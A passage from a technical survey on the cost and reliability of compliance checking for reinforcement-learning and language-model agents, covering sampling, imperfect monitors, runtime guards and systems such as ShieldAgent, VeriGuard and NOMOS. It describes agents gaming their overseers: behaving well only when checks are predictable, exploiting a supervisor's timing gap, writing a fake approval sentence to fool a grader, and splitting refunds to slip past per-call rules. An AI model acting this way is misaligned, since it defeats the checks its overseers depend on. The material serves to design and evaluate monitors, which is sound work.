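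The model checker can also handle a contrary-to-duty obligation. In another test, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave the drone a high reward for reaching a checkpoint, so that it ought to go there next. If the wind instead pushes it north, towards the playground, it ought to return to its starting cell and try again. They forced the drone north in the model and checked the second obligation from there.

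### Changing the policy until it complies

If the check fails, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change the policy directly rather than adjusting the reward and training again. The drone can act in 16 cells and has four actions in each, so its policy consists of 64 action probabilities. Their program computes how a small change in each probability would affect the chance of avoiding the playground and the expected reward.

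Their best method alternates between these two goals. While the chance of avoiding the playground is below 75 per cent, the program changes the policy in the direction that raises it, and above 75 per cent, in the direction that raises the reward. With this method, the drone's expected reward fell from a maximum of 142 to almost 120. Following the average of the two directions instead raised the chance of compliance to nearly 100 per cent, but the reward dropped to just under 110.

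The alternating method earns more reward because its policy breaks the norm almost as often as the threshold allows. A threshold of 75 per cent permits the drone to enter the playground on one trip in four, and a policy that maximises reward tends to approach that rate. Designers therefore have to set the threshold to match the risk that people would accept. The chance of compliance also moves above and below the threshold during the search, so designers must stop at a policy that is above it.

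In a second experiment, the agent explored 24 random grids without knowing the rewards. It was obliged to have at least a 75 per cent chance of avoiding cells with coins, although each coin was worth 5 points. A shield blocked unsafe actions during exploration. When the shielded agent learned only from rewards, its average chance of complying without the shield fell below 20 per cent. An agent trained with a normative supervisor had the same weakness in Pac-Man. With the alternating method, the average rose but levelled out below the 75 per cent threshold. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that designers could remove the shield after this training to save computation, but on these figures designers would have to verify each policy first.

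A policy that depends only on the present state can't follow some sensible rules well. Suppose the drone may fly over the playground only after a cargo inspection at the checkpoint. A policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40, because the drone had to behave the same way before and after the inspection, so it couldn't take the short route afterwards. Adding the state of an automaton to the drone's state, as a restraining bolt does, would fix this but make the model larger.

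Makarova and Abbas start from a policy that meets the obligation and change one state's action at a time. In each state, their program considers only the actions that appear to keep the probability of compliance high enough, and switches to the one with the highest expected reward if that is an improvement. It stops when no single switch helps.

They prove that this ends in a local optimum, which may be far from the best compliant policy. In one test the program stopped at a policy with an expected reward of 26.03, while the best compliant policy had 78.71. Occasional random switches helped, but for a harder obligation the program found the best policy in only 42 of 100 attempts, even with the best setting. The two models had four and six states, and the runs took between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds on a laptop. Tests this small don't show whether the method would work on a model the size of the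 cart's.

The published test for acceptable actions can also accept an action that makes the policy violate the norm. Suppose a robot must reach a charger with probability at least 0.9, and its current policy drives straight there, so its probability is 1. To judge the action "stay put", the program looks up the probability stored for the next state, which is the robot's current cell. That value is 1 because it assumes the robot will drive to the charger from there, so the program accepts staying put. If staying earns more reward, the policy switches to it and the robot never reaches the charger. Makarova and Abbas checked that the final policies in their experiments complied, and anyone using the method should do the same.

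### What makes a verification invalid

A verification covers every run of the model, so its result can be wrong if the model is wrong. In the corner example, suppose the real wind is stronger and each of the three wrong directions has a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1. The drone then gets past with probability 0.4, stays put with probability 0.4 and enters the playground with probability 0.2. The equation becomes x = 0.2 + 0.4x, which gives x = 0.33. The drone avoids the playground 67 per cent of the time and no longer meets its obligation, although its policy hasn't changed. Wrong labels have a similar effect, because the proof assumes the drone knows which cell it is in.

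Further learning also makes the result out of date, because a changed policy produces a different Markov chain. Repeating a 25-second verification after each of 3,000 training episodes would add almost 21 hours to training. It makes more sense to freeze and verify the policy after each batch of learning.

When a norm changes, the designers have to write a new formula but can reuse the model. If the old policy passes the new check, the agent does not need retraining. This could be an advantage over norm-guided reinforcement learning (NGRL), where the designers have to retrain the agent before they know whether the new norm makes any difference.

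### Running the prover only on suspicious steps

Many agents act in environments that nobody can model accurately. Neufeld's reporting module reduces checking for such agents by using violation counts learned in training. When an agent acts, the module looks up the stored count for that state and action, and reruns the prover only if the count is positive. The prover then identifies which norms the agent violated and why they applied.

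If one step in 100 has a positive count, the module runs the prover 10,000 times in a million steps. This takes 11 seconds, compared with about 18 minutes for checking every step.

The module misses any violation not reflected in its stored count. If Pac-Man eats a ghost in an arrangement of ghosts and pellets that never came up in training, the count is still zero, so the module doesn't call the prover. Many of the 142 eaten ghosts were probably such cases, which the module would not have reported. Its reports help explain known violations, but a lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance.

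To catch the new situations, one could mark untried actions as unknown, as a cache does, and run the prover on those too. This wouldn't help after the norms change, because a count of zero that was correct under the old norms may be wrong under the new ones.

### How much a clean sample proves

Random sampling doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. An engineer picks steps at random from the agent's operation and runs the prover on each. The agent only has to record its labels and actions, so the prover can check them later on another computer, without a time limit.

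Suppose the agent violates a norm in a fraction p of its steps. The probability that n independently sampled steps contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000 and p = 0.1 per cent, this is just under 5 per cent, and it is lower for any larger p. If a sample of 3,000 steps contains no violations, the rate is therefore below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In general, when a sample contains no violations, the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3/n.

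Each sampled step takes one run of the prover. The last column applies to an agent that makes 50 decisions a second:

| Steps sampled, no violations | Upper limit on the rate | Time in the prover | Violations at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.3 seconds | one every 20 seconds |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 33 seconds | one every 3 minutes |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5.5 minutes | one every 33 minutes |
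| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 55 minutes | one every 5.6 hours |

Three seconds is very little time to spend on a proof, but a robot that broke a rule every 20 seconds would be unacceptable for most purposes. A single violation in a sample of 3,000 steps also weakens the result, raising the upper limit to about 0.16 per cent.

The calculation assumes that steps are independent, but neighbouring steps are usually alike. Suppose an engineer checks 3,000 steps by taking all 100 steps from each of 30 forest crossings. If bandits attack on only one crossing in 50, the sample may well contain no attack. In the worst case, where each crossing is either wholly compliant or wholly non-compliant, an engineer who finds no violations in 30 crossings can conclude only that fewer than about 10 per cent of crossings are non-compliant. Taking one random step from each of 3,000 crossings would make the sampled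 steps independent, so the calculation would apply to the full 3,000.

Most steps also provide little evidence about compliance with a conditional norm. The merchant's duty to negotiate applies only under attack. If attacks take up 1 per cent of its steps, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if the merchant complied in all 30, it might still fight in almost one attack out of 10.

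Rare, grave violations are the hardest to find this way. If a delivery robot makes one dangerous move in a million steps, a sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. The move would also count the same as a trivial breach in the overall rate. Engineers can improve their chances by sampling unevenly. For example, they could check every step with a pedestrian nearby and one in 100 of the others. If pedestrians are nearby 1 per cent of the time, the prover runs on about 2 per cent of steps. This works when engineers can identify the dangerous situations with little computation, but it won't help with dangers that nobody anticipated.

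With any sampling design, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the sample. For example, a limit calculated from a month of summer driving doesn't apply to driving in snow. Sampling single steps also can't reveal a missed deadline, but an automaton monitor uses so little computation that it can run at every step.

### Monitors that see only part of the run

The checks described so far need facts that an outside authority often lacks, because sensors are expensive or can't measure what the norm refers to. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) replaces a norm that the available monitor can't fully check with a weaker one that it can check perfectly.

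In their example, a car must not exceed 60 mph on a stretch of ring road, and it can travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. The best substitute norm forbids driving at 80. Every car the camera catches has also broken the original norm, so no driver is punished unfairly, but cars travelling at 70 go unpunished.

For norms with deadlines, the method reports a violation only when the monitor can be sure that one occurred. A prohibition takes effect only when its condition certainly holds, covers only behaviour that is certainly forbidden, and lapses as soon as its end point might have arrived. An obligation counts as fulfilled if the agent might have fulfilled it. Alechina and colleagues prove that any other substitute norm that produces no false accusations misses at least as many violations.

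Finding the substitute takes exponential time because the method tries every combination of the monitor's observations and the norm's conditions. With 30 yes-or-no observations, there can be more than a billion combinations. A much faster method is unlikely, since the problem is at least as hard as interpolation in propositional logic, which means finding a formula that follows from one given formula, implies another, and uses only the variables they share. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some of these formulas are exponentially long. This is another case of amortised checking, because once the program has found the substitute, a monitor needs only a few tests per step and one bit of memory.

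*Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, by Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, addresses which monitors to buy on a limited budget. It gives each monitor a price and each norm a number for the harm a violation causes, then looks for the most useful set of monitors within the budget. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical because each additional monitor doubles the number of combinations. The better shortcut in the paper repeatedly picks the norm with the most harm prevented per unit of extra cost, treating monitors already chosen as free. It handled almost 300 norms in under a second. It doesn't always find the best set, but unlike a plain violation rate, it takes into account how much harm each violation would cause.

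When neither the norms nor the monitors can be changed, a program may be able to infer actions that the monitors missed. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives an example in which robots move between offices and must not enter an occupied one. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in office A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. The cameras record robot 1 moving from A to B, and then robot 3 leaving A. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from E to A unseen, and because robot 1 was still in A when that move began, robot 3 violated the norm. Robot 2 could only have gone to A or E, which were both occupied, so it also violated the norm, although its destination is unknown.

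An exhaustive search for every consistent combination of hidden moves takes exponential time. Criado and Such also give an approximate method that takes polynomial time by considering each robot's possible moves separately. These are the shares of violations detected in simulations with up to 250 robots and 500 offices:

| Corridors with cameras | Observed actions only | With approximate reconstruction |
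|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

The method needs no extra cameras, and at 20 per cent coverage it doubled the number of violations found. It did about as well as the exhaustive search in small scenarios with this one norm, but with many random norms and interacting actions, the exhaustive search detected about 18 per cent more violations on average.

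Criado and Such assume that actions have predictable results and that only the robots' actions change the world. In the drone's city, a monitor that detected the drone moving north couldn't determine whether the drone had chosen that move or the wind had pushed it. Reconstruction therefore suits warehouses and computer networks better than the random environments where reinforcement learning is most useful.

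### When the agent learns how often it is checked

A learning agent responds to the penalties it receives, so the rate of checking can affect its behaviour. The merchant whose goods are worth 10 points unloads because fighting carries an extra penalty of 15. If the supervisor checks only a random tenth of the steps, the average penalty falls to 1.5, and the merchant learns to fight.

In *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* (2015), Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues studied agents that don't know in advance how likely an enforcer is to detect a violation. The agents learn this from experience, along with everything else about their environment. They found violations rewarding when enforcement was lax, and less so as enforcement increased.

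A designer can use the same arithmetic to save prover runs in training. Checking a random tenth of the steps cuts prover runs by 90 per cent, and raising the penalty from 15 to 150 makes up for the missed checks. In NGRL with strict priority for the norms, the penalty doesn't need to be raised, because random checks act like a smaller penalty and the size of the penalty doesn't matter there. However, the agent receives penalties less often, so it needs more training to estimate them, and the added noise would usually break the exact ties that violation counting relies on.

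The checks must also be unpredictable. If the agent's state reveals when a check is coming, the agent can learn to comply only during checks.

### Detecting a violation and preventing it

A sampled check happens after the agent acts. Criado and Such distinguish enforcement, which reacts to violations, from regimentation, which makes them impossible. Online compliance checking and shields are forms of regimentation, at least where a compliant action exists.

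The value of detection depends on how long a violation lasts. Suppose a robot makes 50 decisions a second and a supervisor checks one in 100 at random. If the robot parks in front of a fire exit, the supervisor will notice after two seconds on average and can order it to move. If the robot pushes someone in a single step, the supervisor has a 1 per cent chance of noticing, and will notice too late to prevent the harm.

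Preventing violations requires deciding whether each action is allowed before the agent takes it, and for norms that cover behavior over time, it may also require looking far ahead. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies guards, which take the run so far and return the next states that the agent may enter. A good guard blocks every run that violates the norm, allows every run that complies, and always leaves the agent at least one next state.

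Some norms have no such guard. One example is a duty to visit the gate eventually, with no deadline. The agent can still comply after any finite wait, so a guard that allows every compliant run must always let it wait another step, even if it never goes. A guard could send the agent to the gate immediately, but that would forbid many compliant runs in which it goes later.

A ban on certain states is much easier to enforce, because the guard has to look only one step ahead if someone has listed the forbidden next states beforehand. But Alechina and colleagues also show that some enforceable norms need a guard that looks as far ahead as the longest path through the model that never repeats a state. In a model with thousands of states, that path could be thousands of steps long, and the guard would have to search that far before allowing the agent's next move.

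## Compliance checks for agents built on language models

A language-model agent receives a request in ordinary language and acts by writing tool calls, such as a database lookup or a bank transfer. Other software carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. Developers train many of these models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks. The norms usually come as text, such as a company policy, and don't refer to a fixed list of labels.

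A shop's customer-service agent might have the rule "no refund above 100 dollars without approval". A program can read the amount from the tool call and compare it with 100 almost instantly. It is harder to check whether somebody has approved the refund. The approval may be recorded in a database field or in an email where a manager writes "fine by me", and interpreting the email may take another call to a language model.

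The agent's steps are also much slower than those of a game-playing agent. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports an average of 25.4 seconds for a whole run of a code-writing agent and 2.83 ms for evaluating a rule's conditions, so ten such checks would add about 0.1 per cent to the run. A live prover for defeasible deontic logic, which takes about 1.1 ms per run, would also add negligible time. A second model call would add much more, since *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) reports that asking the language model GPT-4o once whether a recorded run complied with a policy took more than six seconds. Establishing the facts therefore takes far more computation than deriving the verdict from them.

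### Hand-written rules before each tool call

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules that a program evaluates while the agent runs. The refund rule could look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    amount_above_100
    !approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The two names under `check` stand for short functions that return true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". The rule works as follows:

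1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AgentSpec intercepts it before anything happens.
2. AgentSpec looks for rules whose trigger matches the call.
3. It evaluates the conditions of each matching rule. The rule fires if all of them are true.
4. It carries out the rule's enforcement. It can stop the agent, ask a person, substitute another action, or have the language model reconsider.

An $80 refund goes through because the first condition is false. A $150 refund without approval waits for a person. The check takes milliseconds if `approved` reads a database field, but seconds if it has to call a model to interpret an email.

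Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 750 risky instructions for a code-writing agent, 30 in each of 25 categories. They report that the rules caught over 90 per cent of unsafe executions. By their category counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333, or 79 per cent. The figure rises to 91 per cent without two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. People who inspected the 333 flagged programs judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

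In a second test, an agent that carries out household tasks stopped performing any of the hazardous ones, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every traffic violation. The rules suited the tests well because they were written from descriptions of the risks being tested.

### Policy text turned into weighted rules

Writing rules by hand becomes laborious when a policy runs to hundreds of pages. ShieldAgent builds its rules from the text, in four steps before the agent runs:

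1. GPT-4o extracts individual policies from the document, with their definitions and scope.
2. It translates each policy into a rule in temporal logic. The refund rule becomes (`over_100` ∧ ¬`approved`) → ¬`issue_refund`.
3. It rewrites vague rules so that a program can observe their conditions, and merges duplicates.
4. A program groups the rules by the action they govern and learns a weight for each from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour.

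When the agent proposes a refund, ShieldAgent retrieves only the rules about refunds. It plans how to check whether each condition in those rules holds, for instance by searching the conversation for an approval, and carries out the plan with language models and other tools. It then runs code that checks each rule against the results. It stores plans that worked to reuse for similar actions.

ShieldAgent makes its final decision by comparing two possible situations with the same facts, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't. The probability of each is proportional to exp(Σ θᵣ), where θᵣ is the weight of rule r and the sum covers the rules that the situation satisfies. ShieldAgent allows the action if the probability of acting minus that of not acting is at least ε, a threshold the user sets.

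Suppose the refund rule is the only one, with a weight of 2, and ε is −0.1. An unapproved refund of 150 dollars breaks the rule, so it scores exp(0) = 1, while making no refund scores exp(2) = 7.39. The probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, and the difference of −0.76 is below ε, so the refund is blocked. With approval, making the refund and not making it both satisfy the rule, so the difference is 0 and the refund goes ahead.

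If training had given the rule a weight of only 0.1, the probabilities would be 0.475 and 0.525. The difference of −0.05 is above the threshold, so ShieldAgent would label an unapproved refund as safe. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and treating them all as absolute could cause many false alarms. As a result, a "safe" label doesn't prove compliance with every rule. ShieldAgent also lists the rules an action violates, so a designer could use that list to block any action that violates a rule that must never be broken.

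Chen and colleagues compared ShieldAgent with other methods on recorded runs of web agents, half of them compliant. These are the results for runs in which an attacker had tampered with the agent's memory:

| Method | Accuracy | False alarms | GPT-4o queries per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question about the whole policy | 73.3% | 7.6% | 1 | 6.3 s |
| One question per rule | 82.0% | 18.1% | 27.1 | 75.3 s |
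| GuardAgent, which writes checking code for each request | 81.4% | 14.3% | 13.6 | 62.3 s |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% | 5.6% | 9.5 | 31.1 s |

When the attacker had tampered with the web pages instead, ShieldAgent reached 91.7 per cent in 33.8 seconds. It is faster than asking about every rule, mainly because it skips irrelevant ones, but still takes about five times as long as asking a single question. The query counts also leave out two small models that Chen and colleagues trained to do some of the searching and checking.

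Accuracy on recorded runs didn't fully carry over to live use. When ShieldAgent checked an agent's actions one by one and gave it feedback, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 67.9 to 80.5 per cent on a map website. On the software platform GitLab it rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent, so nearly half of the completed tasks still broke a policy.

### Code proved correct in advance

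VeriGuard, which Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, developed at Google, moves more of the reasoning to before deployment, as the normative filter does for a small set of labels. A language model translates the policy into a Python function. For refunds, a simplified version would be:

```python
def policy(amount, approved):
    return amount <= 100 or approved
```

The preparation has four stages:

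1. The model writes the function and, separately, a list of logical constraints that it should satisfy.
2. Another step looks for ambiguities in the request, such as who may approve a refund. The user resolves them or, if no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading.
3. The model generates tests and corrects the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its constraints. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model for another attempt.

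The proof has the form {C_pre} p {C_post}, which means that if the conditions C_pre hold before program p runs, the conditions C_post hold afterwards. Here C_post could be that whenever the function returns true, the amount is at most 100 or somebody has approved the refund. Nagini proves this for all possible amounts, whereas tests cover only the amounts somebody thought of.

During operation, the function itself should take almost no time. But it needs values for `amount` and `approved`, and VeriGuard uses a language model to extract them from the agent's inputs and outputs before every check. Miculicich and colleagues don't report the latency, so the total could be from a fraction of a second to several seconds, depending on the model. The proof doesn't cover the extraction. If the model extracts an approval from an attacker's sentence "the manager approved this", the function will permit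 the refund even though it works as proved.

On a benchmark of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced their average success rate from 51.9 per cent to zero for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking a language model whether each action complied also reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the agent then completed 40.2 per cent of its tasks, compared with 63.3 per cent with VeriGuard.

Much of this advantage may come from what VeriGuard does after it finds a violation. The best version stopped the offending tool call, told the agent which policy it had violated and asked for a new plan. When Miculicich and colleagues used the same verified code only to block the action, the agent completed just 38.1 per cent of its tasks. The benchmark can't show how much formal verification adds, because successful attacks had already dropped to zero without it.

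Two further tests measured how accurately VeriGuard judged whether users had permission for what they requested. It classified every request correctly in the test on hospital databases. In the test on web tasks, its accuracy was between 95.1 and 97.2 per cent, below the 98.4 per cent of AGrail, a competing system that uses a language model to do the checking.

### Solvers, plans and the order of events

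Suppose a customer is owed 150 dollars and the agent issues two refunds of 75. Each call complies with the refund rule as written above, so checking each call separately finds no violation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a general weakness, because the defences that come with such agents mostly evaluate one call or prompt at a time, while a harmful sequence may consist of calls that are each ordinary on their own.

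The remedy is to write a rule that covers the history, such as a limit on the total refunded on an order since the last approval. To check this rule, a monitor only has to store a running total, much as a temporal automaton keeps a small memory. *VIGIL* (2026) instead checks each decision with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. Because the record of a run is finite, a temporal condition can be rewritten as an ordinary formula about the steps in that record. If the record breaks the policy, the solver returns the conflicting conditions, which identify the offending call.

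SMT solvers can compare amounts and add them up, which propositional defeasible deontic logic cannot do. But a checker that builds its formula from the whole record at every step has to reread that record each time, which an automaton avoids. The rereading matters little for an agent that makes 20 tool calls, but it matters more for one that works for days.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) restricts its rules to conditions on the outputs of past tool calls. Such rules can still express requirements like "an approval must come before a large refund", and every condition can be evaluated as true or false when the decision is made.

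A program can also use a solver to check a whole plan before the agent takes its first step. *Soteria* (2026) verifies that every tool call in the plan meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible run complies with the policy. Suppose a plan looks up the refund amount, issues the refund if it is below 100 dollars and requests approval if it is above 100. Soteria would reject this plan because it has no branch for exactly 100 dollars. A check before each call would find no violation, and the agent would get stuck only when a customer requested a refund of exactly 100 dollars.

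### When the formal rule doesn't match the text

All these proofs concern the formal rule, so a proof can be correct even if the rule misstates the policy. The refund sentence doesn't say whether the limit applies per refund, per order or per customer, whether it includes store credit, whose approval counts, or whether one approval covers a second attempt if the first refund fails. A formal rule has to settle each of these questions, at least implicitly, and a solver can't determine whether the rule settles them as the people who wrote the policy intended.

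*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that its system enforces the formal policy correctly, but that the language model translating the text into that policy may omit a clause, add an unsupported rule or misstate a condition. *interwhen* (2026) has a similar gap. A language model derives a specification from the policy, then writes a checker in Lean, a proof language, with a proof that the checker matches the specification, but no proof connects the specification to the original text.

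Another risk is that VeriGuard's function and constraints can share an error, because the model generates both from the same text in similar ways. If it wrongly takes the limit to be 1,000 dollars both times, the function meets its constraints and the proof succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues therefore say that their guarantee depends on the user checking the generated constraints by hand.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) has the best measurements of these errors. Its compiler turns a policy into a gate that allows or blocks each tool call. A person first prepares a vocabulary of conditions (34 for three kinds of customer service), which restores something like a fixed list of labels. A language model then matches policy sentences to conditions and tools five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the attempts. The finished gate takes microseconds to check a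 tool call and doesn't use a language model.

The compiler also looks for rules that can't work. It repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the candidate rules for an airline and 13 per cent for a retailer. One candidate rule was based on the policy's requirement to authenticate customers before doing anything else. It blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools that perform it, so every conversation would have deadlocked. A larger, state-of-the-art model made some of the same kinds of error, so using a better model to translate the policy doesn't remove the need for the check.

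Some compiled rules run without error but don't match the policy they came from. For example, a telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are allowed. Yu and colleagues found this by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replay is good at finding rules that forbid too much but weaker at finding rules that permit too much, since successful runs may contain few violations.

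With repaired rules, the gate reduced the share of database-changing calls that were violations from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline, and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retailer. The airline agent also made fewer such calls, 116 instead of 353, but completed at least as many tasks. In a workplace-chat test, a repair that stopped all the remaining attacks cut the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

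The form of a rule also determines what a gate does when a fact is missing. A gate with no record of whether a large refund was approved may let it through under the rule "forbid large refunds if approval is absent", but blocks it under "require approval before a large refund". Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for approvals. Their gate also accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own statements. Each approval covers a single attempt.

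A solver can help find mistranslations if someone supplies a second description of the task. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to search for a sequence of tool calls on which the generated checks and a separate model of the workflow disagree. Each disagreement is a case to examine, such as a run in which a refund is issued before it is approved. The solver can't detect a mistake that both descriptions share.

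Human review remains common. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers three customer-service policies with 45 rules that a program drafted and people corrected. The rules cover only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. However, *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) cites earlier findings that translating access policies by hand is laborious and error-prone.

With a language model, compliance rules can take longer to review than to write. In *ActPlane* (2026), a language-model agent translated 607 policies into operating-system rules in 34 minutes, at 2.8 cents each. The paper puts the price of a hand-written rule at about 11 dollars, so the whole set would cost about 17 dollars instead of nearly 6,700. This excludes checking that the rules match the policies, which would take about 50 hours if an engineer needed five minutes per rule.

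### Sending only doubtful cases to an expensive check

Some norms don't reduce to a rule about tool calls. "Don't pressure customers into declining a refund" requires a judgement about the conversation. A cascade limits how often an expensive model has to make such judgements. A cheap classifier examines every case, clears those that look safe and passes the rest to the expensive model. The expected cost per case is

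cheap cost + escalated share × expensive cost.

For example, the first stage could be the single question that took Chen and colleagues 6.3 seconds, and the second could be ShieldAgent, at 31.1 seconds. If the first stage escalates 10 per cent of runs, the average is 6.3 + 0.1 × 31.1 = 9.4 seconds per run, less than a third of the time ShieldAgent takes alone. The cascade saves time as long as it escalates fewer than about 80 per cent of runs. With a 3 ms rule as the first stage and the same 10 per cent escalation rate, the average would fall to 3.1 seconds.

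Doubtful cases take longer than average. An escalated run goes through both stages and takes 37.4 seconds, longer than if ShieldAgent had checked it directly.

The cascade also misses every violation that the first-stage classifier clears. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain a violation. The classifier escalates 18 of them along with 82 compliant runs, which gives the 10 per cent above. If the second model, which uses more compute, then detects 90 per cent of the violations it receives, the cascade catches about 16 of the 20, or 81 per cent. The designer can lower the classifier's threshold to escalate more violations, but this also escalates more compliant runs. A cascade is also easier to attack, since an attacker only has to mislead the classifier to avoid the second model.

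The first stage can simply check the type of tool being called. Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, a system in which a language model reviews every call that would change the database, while lookups pass without review. Over 250 simulated airline conversations, the reviewer ran 347 times, or 1.4 times per conversation. The average conversation took 74 per cent longer, so a few escalations can still add a lot of time if each one is slow.

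*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a reviewing model more often, running it once before the agent answers each user message. The model runs again only if the agent attempts a change that the reviewed workflow doesn't authorise. Ordinary code can detect these attempts.

The share of cases escalated to a person also depends on where the system operates. The AgentSpec rules escalated 79 per cent of the code agent's programs, but every instruction in that test was risky. The share would presumably be far lower in ordinary office work, though measuring it would require a trial on real traffic.

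### Model graders in training

A language model can also serve as a grader during reinforcement learning. After the agent attempts a task, the grader reads the attempt and the written rules and returns a score. The training program combines this score with the task reward and adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader has the same role as the prover in norm-guided reinforcement learning, but it can apply norms that nobody has formalised.

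By a standard approximation, a model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes, and about 6N for each token it learns from. Generating a sample of T tokens and learning from it takes about 8NT operations. Checking compliance with a grader of M parameters, which reads the sample and a written policy of P tokens, adds about 2M(T + P) operations.

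If the grader is as large as the agent and the policy is as long as the sample, grading adds 4NT operations, or 50 per cent, to the rest of the training. A grader a tenth of the size adds 5 per cent. Processing the policy once and reusing the result for every sample, as PolicyGuide does for its reviewing model, would cut the 50 per cent to about 25. But checking each of 27 rules with a separate question, with the full-size grader rereading the sample each time, takes at least 54NT operations, almost seven times as many as the rest of the training.

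These figures favour small graders, but a small grader is likely to make more errors, and the agent may learn to exploit them. The danger depends more on the kind of error than on the number. Suppose the agent gains 10 points for completing a refund and loses 20 for a detected violation. If the grader misses a random 5 per cent of violations, an unapproved refund averages 10 − 0.95 × 20 = −9 points, so the agent learns to avoid it.

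Suppose that the grader misses violations only when the agent writes "the manager has approved this". Before training, the sentence appears in one violation in 1,000, so the grader catches 99.9 per cent of violations in a test. But during training, the agent gains 10 points for an unapproved refund if it writes the sentence and loses 10 if it doesn't. The sentence becomes more common, until most violations contain it and the grader catches almost none. The test result was accurate only for the agent before training. The Pac-Man agent learned to exploit the timing gap in its supervisor in much the same way.

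Graders can also wrongly flag compliant runs. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, asking about one rule at a time did this for 18 per cent of them. An agent trained with such a grader might learn to refuse legitimate refunds, because refusing is less likely to bring a penalty.

Designers can close this loophole by having the grader check the tool records for approvals and ignore the agent's claims, as the NOMOS gate does. A more general precaution is to have a second grader that uses more compute re-examine a random sample. If the first grader's scores keep rising while the second's don't, the agent has probably found an error in the first grader. Designers can also penalize violations found in these audits, as long as the penalty is large enough to make up for the samples the audits skip. However, graders built on similar models may miss the same violations, which the audits would then fail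 to detect.

When a norm can be written as a formal rule, code can grade compliance. *AgentLTL* (2026) proposes using the same checks on an agent's record to measure, enforce and train compliance. These checks add almost no computation, and the agent's wording cannot affect the result if the facts come from tool records. The agent can still learn to exploit a gap in the rule, for instance by splitting a $150 refund into two of $75 to stay under a per-refund limit.

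*PROBE* (2026) uses a second model to play the customer and look for conversations that lead the agent to break a policy. Each policy has a program that checks the whole run for violations, and a severity between 0.5 and 4 that gives graver violations more weight. The second model can discover new ways to provoke a violation, but if the program for the refund policy checks each payment separately, it will not flag the two refunds of 75 dollars as a violation either.
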